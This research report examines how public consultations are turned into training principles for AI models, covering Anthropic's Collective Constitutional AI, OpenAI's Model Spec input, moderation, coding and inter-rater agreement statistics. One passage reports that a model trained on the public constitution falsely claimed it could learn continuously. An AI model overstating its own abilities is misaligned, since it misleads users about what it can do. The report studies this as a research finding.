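# Interpretive choices when turning open-ended public input into AI behavioral principles

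## How public answers become rules for an AI model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write down how they want the models to behave and train them to behave that way. Company staff write most of this text. Since 2023, two developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have also asked members of the public how a model should behave and turned the answers into rules. In this report, "public input" means the answers people write in their own words, and a "principle" is a written rule that a developer uses to train or judge a model's behavior.

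Public answers need a good deal of editing before they can become rules for an AI model. A thousand people can easily produce more than a thousand sentences, many of them repetitive, some contradictory and a few unreadable, while a training method needs something short and orderly. Somebody has to decide which sentences to keep, which ones mean the same thing, and how to word those that remain.

Anthropic ran its project in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, where participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. An algorithm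 then groups the people who voted alike. The researchers reduced the statements to 75 principles and trained an experimental model on them.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. Researchers turned this material into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the company adopted some of them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the participants' criteria to build a scoring sheet for each of 986 prompts, mainly to diagnose models.

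### The forms a principle takes

A constitution is a list or document of principles that a developer uses to train a model. The simplest form is a list. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* sets out the 75 public principles beside 58 that the company had written itself. Nearly all the public principles are single sentences that follow one pattern, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly" or "Choose the response that is least scary". The principles are unranked, and the list has no guidance for when two of them conflict.

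AI developers now favor long documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Model Spec combines hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, with defaults that they can. It also includes considerations for gray areas and short examples of good and bad answers. Each policy has an authority level, so a user who asks the model to mock them can set aside the default against abuse, but not the rule against helping to build a bomb. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the whole text around five core values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic has similarly moved away from a list. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a "holistic document" that gives reasons for its instructions. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Claude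 as the primary audience.

A rubric applies to only one prompt. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants in Hitzig and colleagues' study wanted the answer to cite real pilot schemes and academic studies, and they objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy. Each of these criteria is a rubric item. Participants rated the items from −10 to 10, where the sign shows whether a response should do what the item describes or avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares.

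The format of the rules determines how each value is weighted. A rubric item has a numerical weight, and a policy in the Model Spec has an authority level. An item on a plain list has neither, so its weight depends on how the training method uses the list.

### Constitutional AI and the weight of a principle

Anthropic's 2023 project used a training method published in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). According to CIP, the method suited public input because it steers a model directly through written principles, which ordinary people can read and could also supply. Earlier methods relied on tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers was better, and those judgments were hard to summarize. Bai and colleagues replaced the human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by 16 sentences, but kept human judgments about helpfulness.

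The method has two stages. The researchers begin with a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt likely to draw out a harmful answer. For example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to criticize its own answer using one principle and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeat this four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

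In the second stage, the new model produces two answers to the same prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, again drawn at random, with a multiple-choice question about which answer fits the principle better. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label for that pair. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 of these labels, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used the combined set to train a preference model, which can score any answer. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the chatbot produce higher-scoring answers.

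The random draw weights each theme by its share of the list. If k of a list's N principles concern the same theme, an even draw applies that theme to about k/N of the comparisons. With 16 principles and 182,831 comparisons, each principle applies to about 11,400. On a list of 75, a theme gets 1.3 percent of the comparisons if it has one principle and 2.7 percent if it has two. Bai and colleagues do not spell this out, but it follows from their procedure, and Huang and colleagues clearly had it in mind when they merged similar statements to avoid "arbitrarily upweighting" an idea. Anthropic's own list does not avoid such repetition, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

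A principle's share of comparisons is only a rough guide to its influence, though. A principle about access for people with disabilities will rarely separate two replies to someone who wants to steal wifi, so the label for that pair should be close to even. There is little direct evidence on the effect of weight. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage and saw no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, but all 16 of their principles dealt with harm and many were near-copies of one another. Their test could not show what happens when the balance shifts between different values, such as honesty and kindness, which is the case that matters for public input.

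### Eight steps, and one statement that went through them

Turning public answers into rules for an AI model involves asking, screening, coding, merging, clustering, choosing, wording and training. One statement from the 2023 project, "AI should be respectful", illustrates each step.

How people are asked for input shapes what they say. Huang and colleagues told participants that their contributions would become rules for training a chatbot. They showed early participants 21 example statements, because people in pilot runs without examples had often been confused about what to propose. Participants also had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. OpenAI's participants saw no list of rules and reacted to particular answers, which encourages more specific complaints.

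Screening removes submissions that are irrelevant, unclear, offensive or otherwise unusable. The researchers kept "AI should be respectful", which is clear and on topic, but removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they judged that a change to the constitution could not give the model the means to report anything. Where they could, they fixed submissions rather than removing them, and expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

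Coding means assigning answers to categories so that analysts can count or compare them. The 2023 project needed little coding because participants wrote single sentences and voted on them. The closest it came was when two researchers separately split up statements containing several ideas in order to count the distinct ones. Long answers require much more judgment from the coder. In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users about their hopes and fears, and its *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on conversations in 70 languages. Nobody can put 81,000 conversations to a vote, so the person or system that sorts them into themes determines the overall findings.

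Merging replaces statements that seem to say the same thing with one statement. Three researchers did this independently and settled their differences by discussion. They kept "AI should be respectful" as a separate principle, even though the final list also includes one about treating humans "with respect and dignity". If they had merged the two, respect in this sense would have been one of 74 principles instead of two of 75, with about half the weight.

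Clustering sorts statements or participants into groups by some measure of similarity. Polis grouped the participants by their votes and found two opinion groups. To choose statements, the researchers then ranked them by a score that rises with agreement in both groups and kept those above a cut-off, such as "AI should be respectful".

The researchers next changed the statement to "Choose the response that is most respectful", because the feedback model needs an instruction for comparing two answers. This principle is number 8 on the published list. The edit is small, but it changes how answers are judged. A single answer could meet or fail the participant's original standard, whereas under the principle the feedback model must choose one answer from every pair, even when both are rude or both are perfectly polite. Training then applied the principle to an average of one comparison in 75.

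Real projects do not strictly follow this order. Huang and colleagues removed some duplicates during screening and merged the rest after choosing which statements to keep, whereas Hitzig and colleagues merged rubric items first and then chose among the results. The order can affect which ideas are kept. When ten people phrase the same idea in ten ways, merging first combines the support for all ten versions, while choosing first requires at least one version to clear the cut-off on its own.

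### Researcher degrees of freedom

Social scientists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices an analyst can make that lead to different results. The term does not imply bad faith. Two careful teams could start from the same 1,127 statements and produce different constitutions, and each team could justify every step. With only two reasonable options at each of the seven steps before training, there would be 128 routes from the question to the list of principles.

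Huang and colleagues write that selecting, merging and rewording statements all "introduce researcher degrees of freedom and potential threats to that validity", meaning the finished principles' claim to represent what the public wants. For example, they stopped adding statements once they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. They note that they could have matched its number of principles instead or set some other threshold. They wanted a list of similar length and density because it was less likely to disrupt a training process they had not modified. That was a sensible practical reason, but it was unrelated to how many rules the participants wanted. To limit their own influence, they had several people do the merging separately and changed as few words as possible. They also recommended that later projects test how far the results depend on such choices.

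### Four ways a choice can alter a public value

An interpretive choice can drop a value altogether. Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of their rubrics, a full one and a core one with at most four items per prompt. In the full rubric on universal basic income, participants on balance favored a short account of how the idea arose, but the core rubric has no such item.

An interpretive choice can also keep a value but change its weight. Merging items on a list does this, as the example of respect showed. Authority levels do it in the Model Spec, where a public preference that enters as a default gives way whenever a user asks for something else. OpenAI acknowledges that public input is less likely to lead to changes near the top of its hierarchy.

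Changes of meaning are harder to spot because the topic stays the same. Another prompt in *CoVal* was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One item in the full rubric called for an answer that would "explicitly assess" the effect on gender equality, including possible benefits and harms for women. The core version reads "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality." An answer could satisfy this version with a single clause and still lack the assessment that someone had wanted.

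Finally, the value can be written into the text accurately without changing the model's behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Staff usually write the spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently elsewhere. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution.

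Anyone who has both the original answers and the finished principles can look for the other three kinds of change by comparing them, but looking for this one requires testing the model. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by Anthropic, so they could attribute any difference in behavior to the constitutions. But they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

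## Deciding which answers count

Project organizers decide whom to ask, how to word the question and which submissions to throw out before anyone codes or counts the answers, so every later step can only use what is left. Anthropic's 2023 project is a good case because the researchers published their criteria, example statements and data.

### Who takes part and what they are asked

Huang and colleagues recruited participants through a survey company and matched the sample to US adults on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, some people had submitted spam or text unrelated to AI. The researchers did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March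 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest in AI than recently reading about it and discussing it, so the participants are a sample of Americans who were already following AI.

Anthropic's invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which encourages short, general commands. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project consulted 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". Few people would finish that sentence by asking for a creative chatbot, yet creativity became a principle in Anthropic's project. The two consultations also used different platforms and participants, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

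Both projects used open questions, which people answer in their own words, rather than closed questions, which offer a list of options. *Increasing the Generalizability of Open-Ended Survey Item Responses* (Diaz, Hitchcock and Norman, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a survey about fruit. A list of ten fruits that omits mangoes will miss them even if they are the favorite, while a much longer list may tire people or put them off altogether. An open question avoids this problem but takes more effort to answer, so more people leave it blank, perhaps because they are short of time or feel they have done enough. A blank answer is therefore poor evidence that someone has no opinion. Clumsy wording is also poor evidence that an opinion is weak.

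Polis combines the two formats by letting participants write statements and vote on other people's. Someone who dislikes writing can still vote, but only on ideas that others wrote down. Huang and colleagues required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, in order to reduce duplicates and nonsense. This widened the gap between people who proposed ideas and people who only voted. The average participant cast between 34 and 38 votes, depending on how participants are counted, so the requirement took up most of a typical visit. Anyone who stopped before 30 votes could not propose anything, while those who continued could propose several rules. In the project's published data, one participant entered five accepted statements within 80 seconds, and two of them, on promoting good mental health and on being an educational tool, became principles.

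Survey researchers often correct for uneven participation by weighting, which gives more influence to people from under-represented groups. In a survey of US school districts, Diaz and colleagues found that weighting lowered the estimated average number of students a district served in its summer programs from 1,680 to 502. They recommend applying the same weights to open answers after coding them. But weighting cannot add ideas that nobody in a group wrote down.

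### The effect of the seed statements

The organizers entered 21 examples, known as seed statements, before the first participant arrived. Huang and colleagues aimed to vary the topics and to mix positive and negative wording. Seven statements drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. Others were deliberately contentious, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities".

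The researchers think it unlikely that the seeds materially affected the result. They point out that 275 statements passed moderation, and argue that only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The published votes contradict that argument. The seeds received about 8,100 votes, roughly a fifth of the total, or an average of about eight per participant. The average seed received 386 votes, compared with about 139 for the average statement. Three seeds received more than 900 votes each, from around a thousand participants.

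One reason is that the seeds were available from the start. The earliest participants had little else to vote on, so they read most or all of the seeds before writing anything. Another reason is how Polis chooses which statement to show next. According to *Comment Routing*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, the software favors statements that help predict where a participant stands. Divisive statements do this well, and the project's *Semi Randomly* confirms that participants are more likely to see them. The researchers had tagged all three of the most viewed seeds as potentially controversial.

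Being shown often did not give the seeds a general advantage in the vote. The researchers' merging table and final list show that nine of the 21 reached the constitution, either alone or combined with similar statements. That is 43 percent, about the same as for all statements, of which slightly under half cleared the cut-off. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's constitution got through, compared with four of the other fourteen, partly because the researchers had meant several of those fourteen to divide people.

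Those five principles complicate any comparison between the public's constitution and the company's. Huang and colleagues estimated that about half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, and they described the public principles as largely "self-generated". Yet "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both, because Anthropic's principle inspired a seed statement that the researchers later turned back into a principle. The first example in their blog post of public views that resemble Anthropic's, a principle about human rights and equality, also began as a seed based on the company's text. Participants supported both ideas by large margins, but agreeing with an idea they were shown is weaker evidence that they care about it than raising it unprompted.

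The public might have proposed the same ideas anyway. For five of the nine successful seeds, participants submitted close equivalents that the researchers later merged with the seed. For instance, they merged the seed about causing no harm with a participant's statement that the AI "should never be harmful to anyone". The other four seeds, on threats, human rights, torture and unreliable information, had no such match, but participants may still have thought of them. Seeds always come before participants' statements, and moderators removed duplicates, so the moderators could have rejected a participant's independent objection to torture as a repeat.

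At most, about four of the 75 principles were included only because of the seeds. This effect is small but not negligible, and it excludes any influence the seeds may have had on what people wrote. All the seeds began with "The AI should" or a negative version of it, and most of the accepted submissions have the same form. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends starting seeds with "I feel" to encourage more personal answers, though this advice is based on experience, not experiments. A future project could measure the influence directly by showing different seeds to randomly chosen groups and comparing their submissions.

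### What the moderators removed

CIP alone moderated the submissions to Anthropic's project, using criteria set in advance. It kept 275 of 1,127 statements, or 24 percent. The 275 appear to include the seed statements, in which case only about 23 percent of the participants' own statements survived. Removing 76 percent of statements was unusually strict for Polis. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) describes a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where moderators removed 289 of 896 comments, or 32 percent, and a group of New Zealand consultations where they removed 294 of 752, or 39 percent.

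The main argument for removing so many statements is that participants have limited patience. If all 1,127 statements had stayed, each would have received about 34 votes on average instead of 139. For a statement that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error on its support would have been about 17 percentage points instead of 8. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends removing spam and duplicates because every pointless statement can use up thousands of votes. By default, Polis hides each new statement until a moderator accepts it, so participants never vote on rejected statements.

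Huang and colleagues say they removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. In their blog post, they add statements that were technically infeasible or concerned product capabilities rather than values. Neither account breaks down the 852 removals by reason. The public would have lost many more ideas if a few hundred statements were removed as "infeasible" than if nearly all were duplicates.

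The researchers also removed some participants, which probably explains a mismatch in their figures. The paper and the blog post both give 38,252 votes and an average of 34 per person, which implies about 1,125 voters. But the paper reports 1,002 participants, who would average 38 votes each, and the post reports "approximately 1,000". Huang and colleagues mention in the post that they removed "invalid participants" from the raw data. The average of 34 may have been calculated before this removal and the 1,002 participants counted after it. If so, the researchers excluded about 120 people. Neither account explains what made a participant invalid.

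### Requests the developer cannot or will not meet

Infeasibility is the most debatable reason for removing a statement. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as infeasible, but the statement also implies a view on whether a chatbot owes more to its user or to the law, and participants never voted on that question. Technical limits also change. A model that can send email can report a crime, and one that can search the web can follow current events, which the moderators also rejected as infeasible.

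Some removals discarded a usable idea along with an unusable one. One participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI, and also wanted the product set up to limit illegal activity. The company decides who may have access, but the second request concerns how the model behaves and closely resembles a principle that reached the constitution, against encouraging unlawful acts. The moderators removed the whole statement, although the Computational Democracy Project advises moderators to split a submission like this and enter the parts separately.

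If a developer excludes answers that ask for something it does not offer, the remaining answers will tend to favor what it already offers. For example, the results would omit someone who would rather restrict access to a chatbot than improve its behavior, and the finished constitution would not show that anyone held that view.

Keeping every infeasible request would cause problems too. One public principle favored responses that showed "learning from mistakes and improvement". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly answered that it could not. The researchers connect the first reply to the principle. This is only one example, but it suggests how training a model on a request for an ability it lacks can teach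 it to claim that ability. A better approach would be to let people vote on infeasible requests but set those requests aside before training. The developer could then pass the popular ones to the staff who decide on products and access.

### People who write less fluently

Removing unclear answers probably affects some participants more than others. Someone writing in a second language may have a definite view and express it badly. The moderators in Anthropic's project seem to have been fairly tolerant of this. They accepted ungrammatical statements such as "The AI should not judge and condemn it users" and rewrote others.

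Rewriting a statement can still change its meaning. One participant's "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users", and later a principle about what users might view as harassment. The participant could equally have meant that the AI should not help one person harass another. A more fluent writer would have made the intended meaning clear, but the moderator had to guess. According to the Computational Democracy Project, Polis does not tell participants whether moderators accepted their statements, so the participant had little chance to correct the guess.

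A strict rule against vague statements would also disproportionately exclude people who struggle to put their views into words. CIP cannot have applied such a rule, since the final constitution asks for the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Answers that seem to contradict themselves need similar care. A person who wants an AI always to tell the truth and never to upset anyone is probably asking for tact. A follow-up question would clarify this, whereas deleting the answer would discard a reasonable request.

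Strange or unpopular opinions are different from unclear ones. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* advises moderators to leave in opinions they find extreme unless these are abusive or hateful, because the vote will show how many people agree. The project seems to have followed this advice, since it put "AI should be an ordained minister" to a vote, where it lost.

We do not know whether less fluent participants had more of their statements removed. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyze their results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. Even a simple comparison of removal rates by age and income would have helped.

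Bhatia and Sukthankar argue that wrongly rejecting a statement does more harm than wrongly accepting it, since voters can still turn down a bad statement but are unlikely to see a rejected one again. They also tested whether a language model, Mixtral, could do the moderators' job, comparing its decisions with those of human moderators on statements from five Polis datasets. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model removes more of the statements that humans removed and fewer of the others. The best of eight setups scored only 0.24, although it rejected just 6 percent of the statements that humans had accepted. The model was bad at spotting duplicates, partly because it considered each statement separately. Current models are far more capable and can read a whole list at once, so the score is a poor guide to their performance. OpenAI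 has since used a language model to clean the criteria its participants wrote.

### What to record

Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* that researchers sometimes don't state which material they chose to code. The team reviewed 956 articles from four leading psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended data. Only 72 of those provided a coding manual.

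A public-input project should keep a log of every submission that it removes or rewrites, with the reason and the person or model responsible. Two entries for Anthropic's project might look like this:

| Original submission | Decision | Reason | Decided by | Text voters saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never sexually harass" | Rewritten | Incomplete sentence; moderator assumed it referred to users | CIP moderator | "The AI should never sexually harass users." |
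| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Removed | Infeasible in 2023; model had no means of reporting | CIP moderator | None |

Polis provides part of this record automatically. The Computational Democracy Project recommends publishing the full data export, which includes every comment and marks those that moderators removed. Rewritten statements are harder to trace. When moderators split a comment, the recommended method is to reject the original and enter the new versions as seeds, which can break the link to the person who wrote the original. In the published data from Anthropic's project, the account that entered the original seeds also entered at least a dozen other accepted statements. Some of these are probably participants' ideas in a moderator's words.

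For a duplicate, the log should identify the original statement, so analysts can count how many people independently had the same idea. For an infeasible request, it should give the date and the missing ability, so the developer can reconsider the request once the technology changes. If a language model made the decision, the log should include the model's version and instructions.

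## Coding answers by hand

Once organizers have decided which answers to include, someone has to sort them before anyone can count how many people made each request. With long answers, such as the reasons OpenAI's participants gave for their rankings, how many people are counted as caring about honesty depends on which answers a coder takes to be about honesty. Survey researchers have coded answers by hand for decades and have measured how often coders disagree and how much this reduces precision.

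### Building a codebook

A codebook is the list of categories, or codes, that coders apply, with definitions and examples. Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2024) describes how the US polling organization built one for a survey that asked people in 24 countries what would improve their democracy. Researchers read random samples of answers, noted recurring ideas and drafted a set of categories. They tried the draft on new samples of at least 75 English answers, reviewed their disagreements and refined the codebook. After five rounds, they judged it clear enough for other people to apply. Coders then used its 25 codes to sort 25,005 answers in 36 languages.

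Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2024) instructed coders to break each answer into separate ideas and code each one. When a respondent gave a reason for an idea, coders coded only the idea. If an idea fit no category, they used a default, such as "Government reform" for large problems with the system. They could choose "Other" only if both the subject and the intent were unclear.

Suppose someone writes that an AI model "should tell me the truth even if I won't like it, because a good doctor would, but it doesn't have to be cruel". Under rules like Pew's, a coder would record two ideas, honesty and kindness, and ignore the comparison to a doctor. If the codebook allowed only one code per answer, the coder would probably choose honesty, and the answer would not count as support for kindness. Either way, the codes would omit how this person wanted to combine the two values, which someone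 writing a principle would most need to know.

Allowing several codes per answer gives more influence to people who write more. In Pew's survey, 73 percent of people in the median country mentioned only one topic, compared with 92 percent in South Korea. In France, Spain, Sweden and the United States, about a quarter or more mentioned two. These differences make percentages hard to compare between countries. Politicians ranked second in Poland, where 10 percent of answers mentioned them, but third in South Africa, where 18 percent did. Pew therefore reported ranks as well as percentages. A public-input project could also give each participant one vote, divided among the ideas in their answer.

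### How fine the categories should be

Categories can be so broad that they hide differences between answers, or so narrow that they separate similar ones. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, had nearly 600 codes for what people liked and disliked about presidential candidates. When staff reviewed this system for ANES's *2008 Open Ended Coding Project*, they found that coders had never used 42 percent of the codes available in 1996. Thirty codes, about 5 percent of the total, covered 60 percent of that year's answers.

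How finely a codebook divides answers can change which value ranks first. If 40 of 100 answers about AI concern honesty and 30 concern privacy, honesty ranks first. If the codebook splits honesty into telling the truth (15 answers), admitting uncertainty (13) and citing sources (12), privacy ranks first, even though the answers are the same. Pew dealt with this by coding finely and combining codes afterward. Its researchers regrouped the 25 codes into 18 main ones and kept eight narrower ones beneath them, so "jobs" became part of "economic reform" but remained available separately.

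A code can also record a topic without recording what the person wanted. Pew's category for individual rights covers both "freedom of speech" and "too much freedom", and its policy category covers both limiting and increasing immigration. Its "No changes" code combines people who think democracy is the best system with people who think it is beyond repair. Such codes may be acceptable for reporting what the public talks about, but a behavioral principle has to specify what the model should do. A code called "sensitive topics" would be useless to an AI developer if half the answers asked the model to discuss them freely and half asked it to refuse. At ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data*, the researcher David RePass recommended separate sets of codes for positive and negative answers, which would avoid this problem.

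Definitions also need to stay the same if a developer wants to repeat a consultation. In 1996, one ANES category covered poor people, needy people and the unemployed, but by 2000 it covered poor, needy and disabled people. Anyone comparing the two years could mistake the new definition for a change in public opinion.

### Measuring agreement

To test a codebook, researchers have two or more people code the same answers independently. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of decisions on which two coders chose the same code. With more than two coders, researchers count the pairs of coders who agree. If four of five coders choose one code and the fifth chooses another, six of the ten pairs agree, so agreement is 60 percent.

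Percentage agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and decide whether each one mentions accessibility for disabled people:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Two coders checking 100 answers for mentions of accessibility agree on 94 of them. But at least one coder found a possible mention in seven answers, and they agree on only one of those seven. The other 93 answers they agree on plainly concern something else.

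Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa*, Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure the agreement between two raters after allowing for chance. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Each coder said yes to 4 percent of the answers and no to 96 percent. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 0.923 of the answers (0.04 × 0.04 for yes plus 0.96 × 0.96 for no). They actually agreed on 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

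Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is also about 0.22 for this table. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders and does not require all of them to code every answer. It can also give partial credit when coders assign overlapping sets of codes to one answer, as Pew's version did for the democracy survey. Researchers often aim for an alpha of at least 0.8, though Pew accepted 0.7 in that survey.

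Chance-corrected measures can be misleading too. Conry-Murray and colleagues used simulations to show that testing agreement repeatedly or adding a category for missing data artificially raises kappa. Coders easily agree that an answer is blank, so including blanks makes the whole codebook seem more reliable. The team also found that 79 percent of the psychology articles with hand-coded data gave details of agreement, but fewer than half as many provided a coding manual, which readers need in order to see what the coders agreed on.

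### How often trained coders disagree

Kalton and Stowell (1979), in *A Study of Coder Variability*, asked six professional coders to code a sample of answers to six survey questions, all of which required judgment to code. They found a "sizeable degree of unreliability", especially for general and catch-all codes. Sturgis (2004), in *The Effect of Coding Error on Time Use Surveys Estimates*, reports that the study's overall reliability ranged from 0.60 to 0.88 depending on the question.

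Catch-all codes probably did badly because a coder uses "other" only after deciding that nothing else fits, so any disagreement about another category's limits can also become a disagreement about "other". Pew's strict rule reduces the use of "Other" but moves some difficult answers into broad defaults such as "Government reform". In a public-input project, vague requests for an AI to be "good" or "acceptable" would probably cause the same trouble, and they are likely to be common.

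A high overall rate of agreement between coders can hide much lower agreement in some categories. Sturgis analyzed a British survey in which people described in their own words what they were doing every ten minutes. Five coders each coded the same 40 diaries, and 94 percent of paired decisions matched. Agreement was 97 percent for personal care, which includes sleep, but only 79 percent for social life. Sleep raised the overall rate because it made up about a third of all entries and people recorded it by drawing a line through the hours, which left coders little to interpret.

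Another study with 94 percent agreement used a much simpler task. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* to a 2020 report on bogus respondents in online polls describes how one senior researcher coded more than 360,000 answers. Five colleagues then shared the checking of 57,599 of them, so that three people in total had coded each one. The colleagues agreed with the primary coder 94 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.85. The checked sample included every respondent with at least one answer that the primary coder had flagged, so it probably over-represented difficult cases. Agreement across all the answers may therefore have been higher.

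The results for individual questions show why researchers need both statistics. Agreement was 96 percent on one question and 92 percent on another, but alpha was lower on the first (0.77, compared with 0.87). Flagged answers were probably rarer for the first question, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

Longer answers are not always easier to code. Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug's *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (2016) examined job descriptions from a large US government survey (32,362 of them, Conrad told the ANES conference). Two coders had classified each description independently, and they agreed less often on long descriptions than on short ones. In a follow-up experiment that varied the length of descriptions and the difficulty of the job terms, extra words reduced agreement when the term was easy to classify and slightly increased it when the term was difficult.

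This suggests that detail helps when the short version is unclear and otherwise gives coders more to disagree about. If the same is true of opinions, asking every participant to write more would not make their answers easier to code, and follow-up questions would be most useful for people whose first answer was ambiguous.

### How small coder effects reduce precision

Some coding mistakes are isolated slips, but others come from a coder's habits. One coder might regularly treat requests for politeness as requests for safety, while another never does. A coder effect is the part of a result that depends on who did the coding. Kalton and Stowell found that the correlations measuring these effects were generally small, but warned that even small values can greatly reduce a survey's precision.

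The reason is that a habit affects every answer the coder handles. Sturgis and the University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Coder Design Effect)* both give this formula for the increase in the variance of a result:

increase = 1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − R).

Here ρ is the intra-coder correlation, the share of the variation in the coded results that comes from differences between coders. The average number of answers per coder is m, and R is the reliability of the category, usually measured by percentage agreement or kappa. Dividing the number of answers by the increase gives the effective sample size, the number of answers that would be equally informative without coder effects.

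Suppose four coders divide 1,000 answers equally, so m is 250, and ρ is only 0.01. With a reliability of 0.8, the increase is a factor of 1 + 0.01 × 249 × 0.2, or about 1.50, and the effective sample is about 668. With a reliability of 0.6, the lowest overall figure from Kalton and Stowell's study, the effective sample is about 500. A simpler formula common in research on interviewers, 1 + ρ(m − 1), leaves out reliability. It gives a factor of 3.49 and an effective sample of about 287, which are best treated as a worst case for coding.

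Using more coders helps because each coder's habits affect fewer answers. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, the effective sample would rise from 668 to about 835 if ten people coded 100 answers each. The project would still pay for only 1,000 coding decisions, but it would have to train six more people.

In the British diary survey, each coder handled about 3,000 diaries. For hobbies and games, Sturgis estimated that ρ was 0.034 and that variance increased by a factor of about 11, which would make 21,000 diaries only as informative as about 1,900. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on five coders and a non-random set of 40 diaries, but even at the bottom of the likely range for ρ, variance would increase by a factor of about 3.7. Ordinary margins of error do not include this loss of precision, so published results can look much more precise than they are.

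### Random slips and shared misreadings

Random miscoding affects all the categories, while a misreading shared by coders raises or lowers the counts for particular values. In a set of 1,000 answers about AI behavior whose correct codes are known, coders might make random mistakes on 10 percent, with each wrong category equally likely. *Automatic Coding of Open-ended Questions into Multiple Classes* (He and Schonlau, 2020) uses this model of error. Alternatively, coders might make no random mistakes but all see the word "safe" in "keep my data safe" and file 60 privacy answers under safety.

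| Category | Correct count | Random mistakes (average result) | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 400 | 380 | 400 |
| Safety | 300 | 293 | 360 |
| Privacy | 200 | 207 | 140 |
| Kindness | 100 | 120 | 100 |

Random mistakes make the large categories smaller and the small ones larger, but the order stays the same. The shared misreading involves 60 mistakes instead of 100, yet it removes almost a third of the support for privacy. If the organizers kept only values with at least 150 mentions, they would drop privacy.

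Double coding, in which two people code the same answers independently, would reveal one person's unusual habits and most random mistakes, since the coders would rarely make the same mistake. It would not reveal the misreading of "safe", because both coders would misread it the same way and agree perfectly. The precision formula would not detect it either, because coders who all share a habit do not differ from one another, so ρ is zero.

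Shared mistakes can come from the coders or from the codebook. When Conrad and colleagues asked coders to explain their decisions aloud, they found that coders used informal rules based on superficial features of the descriptions. The researchers thought these rules probably made coding more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The codebook was at fault when ANES asked people what job William Rehnquist held. The political scientist James Gibson told the conference that coders had to mark "justice on the Supreme Court" as wrong, because the rule required people to identify Rehnquist as the chief justice. Coders who carefully followed this rule would have agreed with each other while understating what the public knew.

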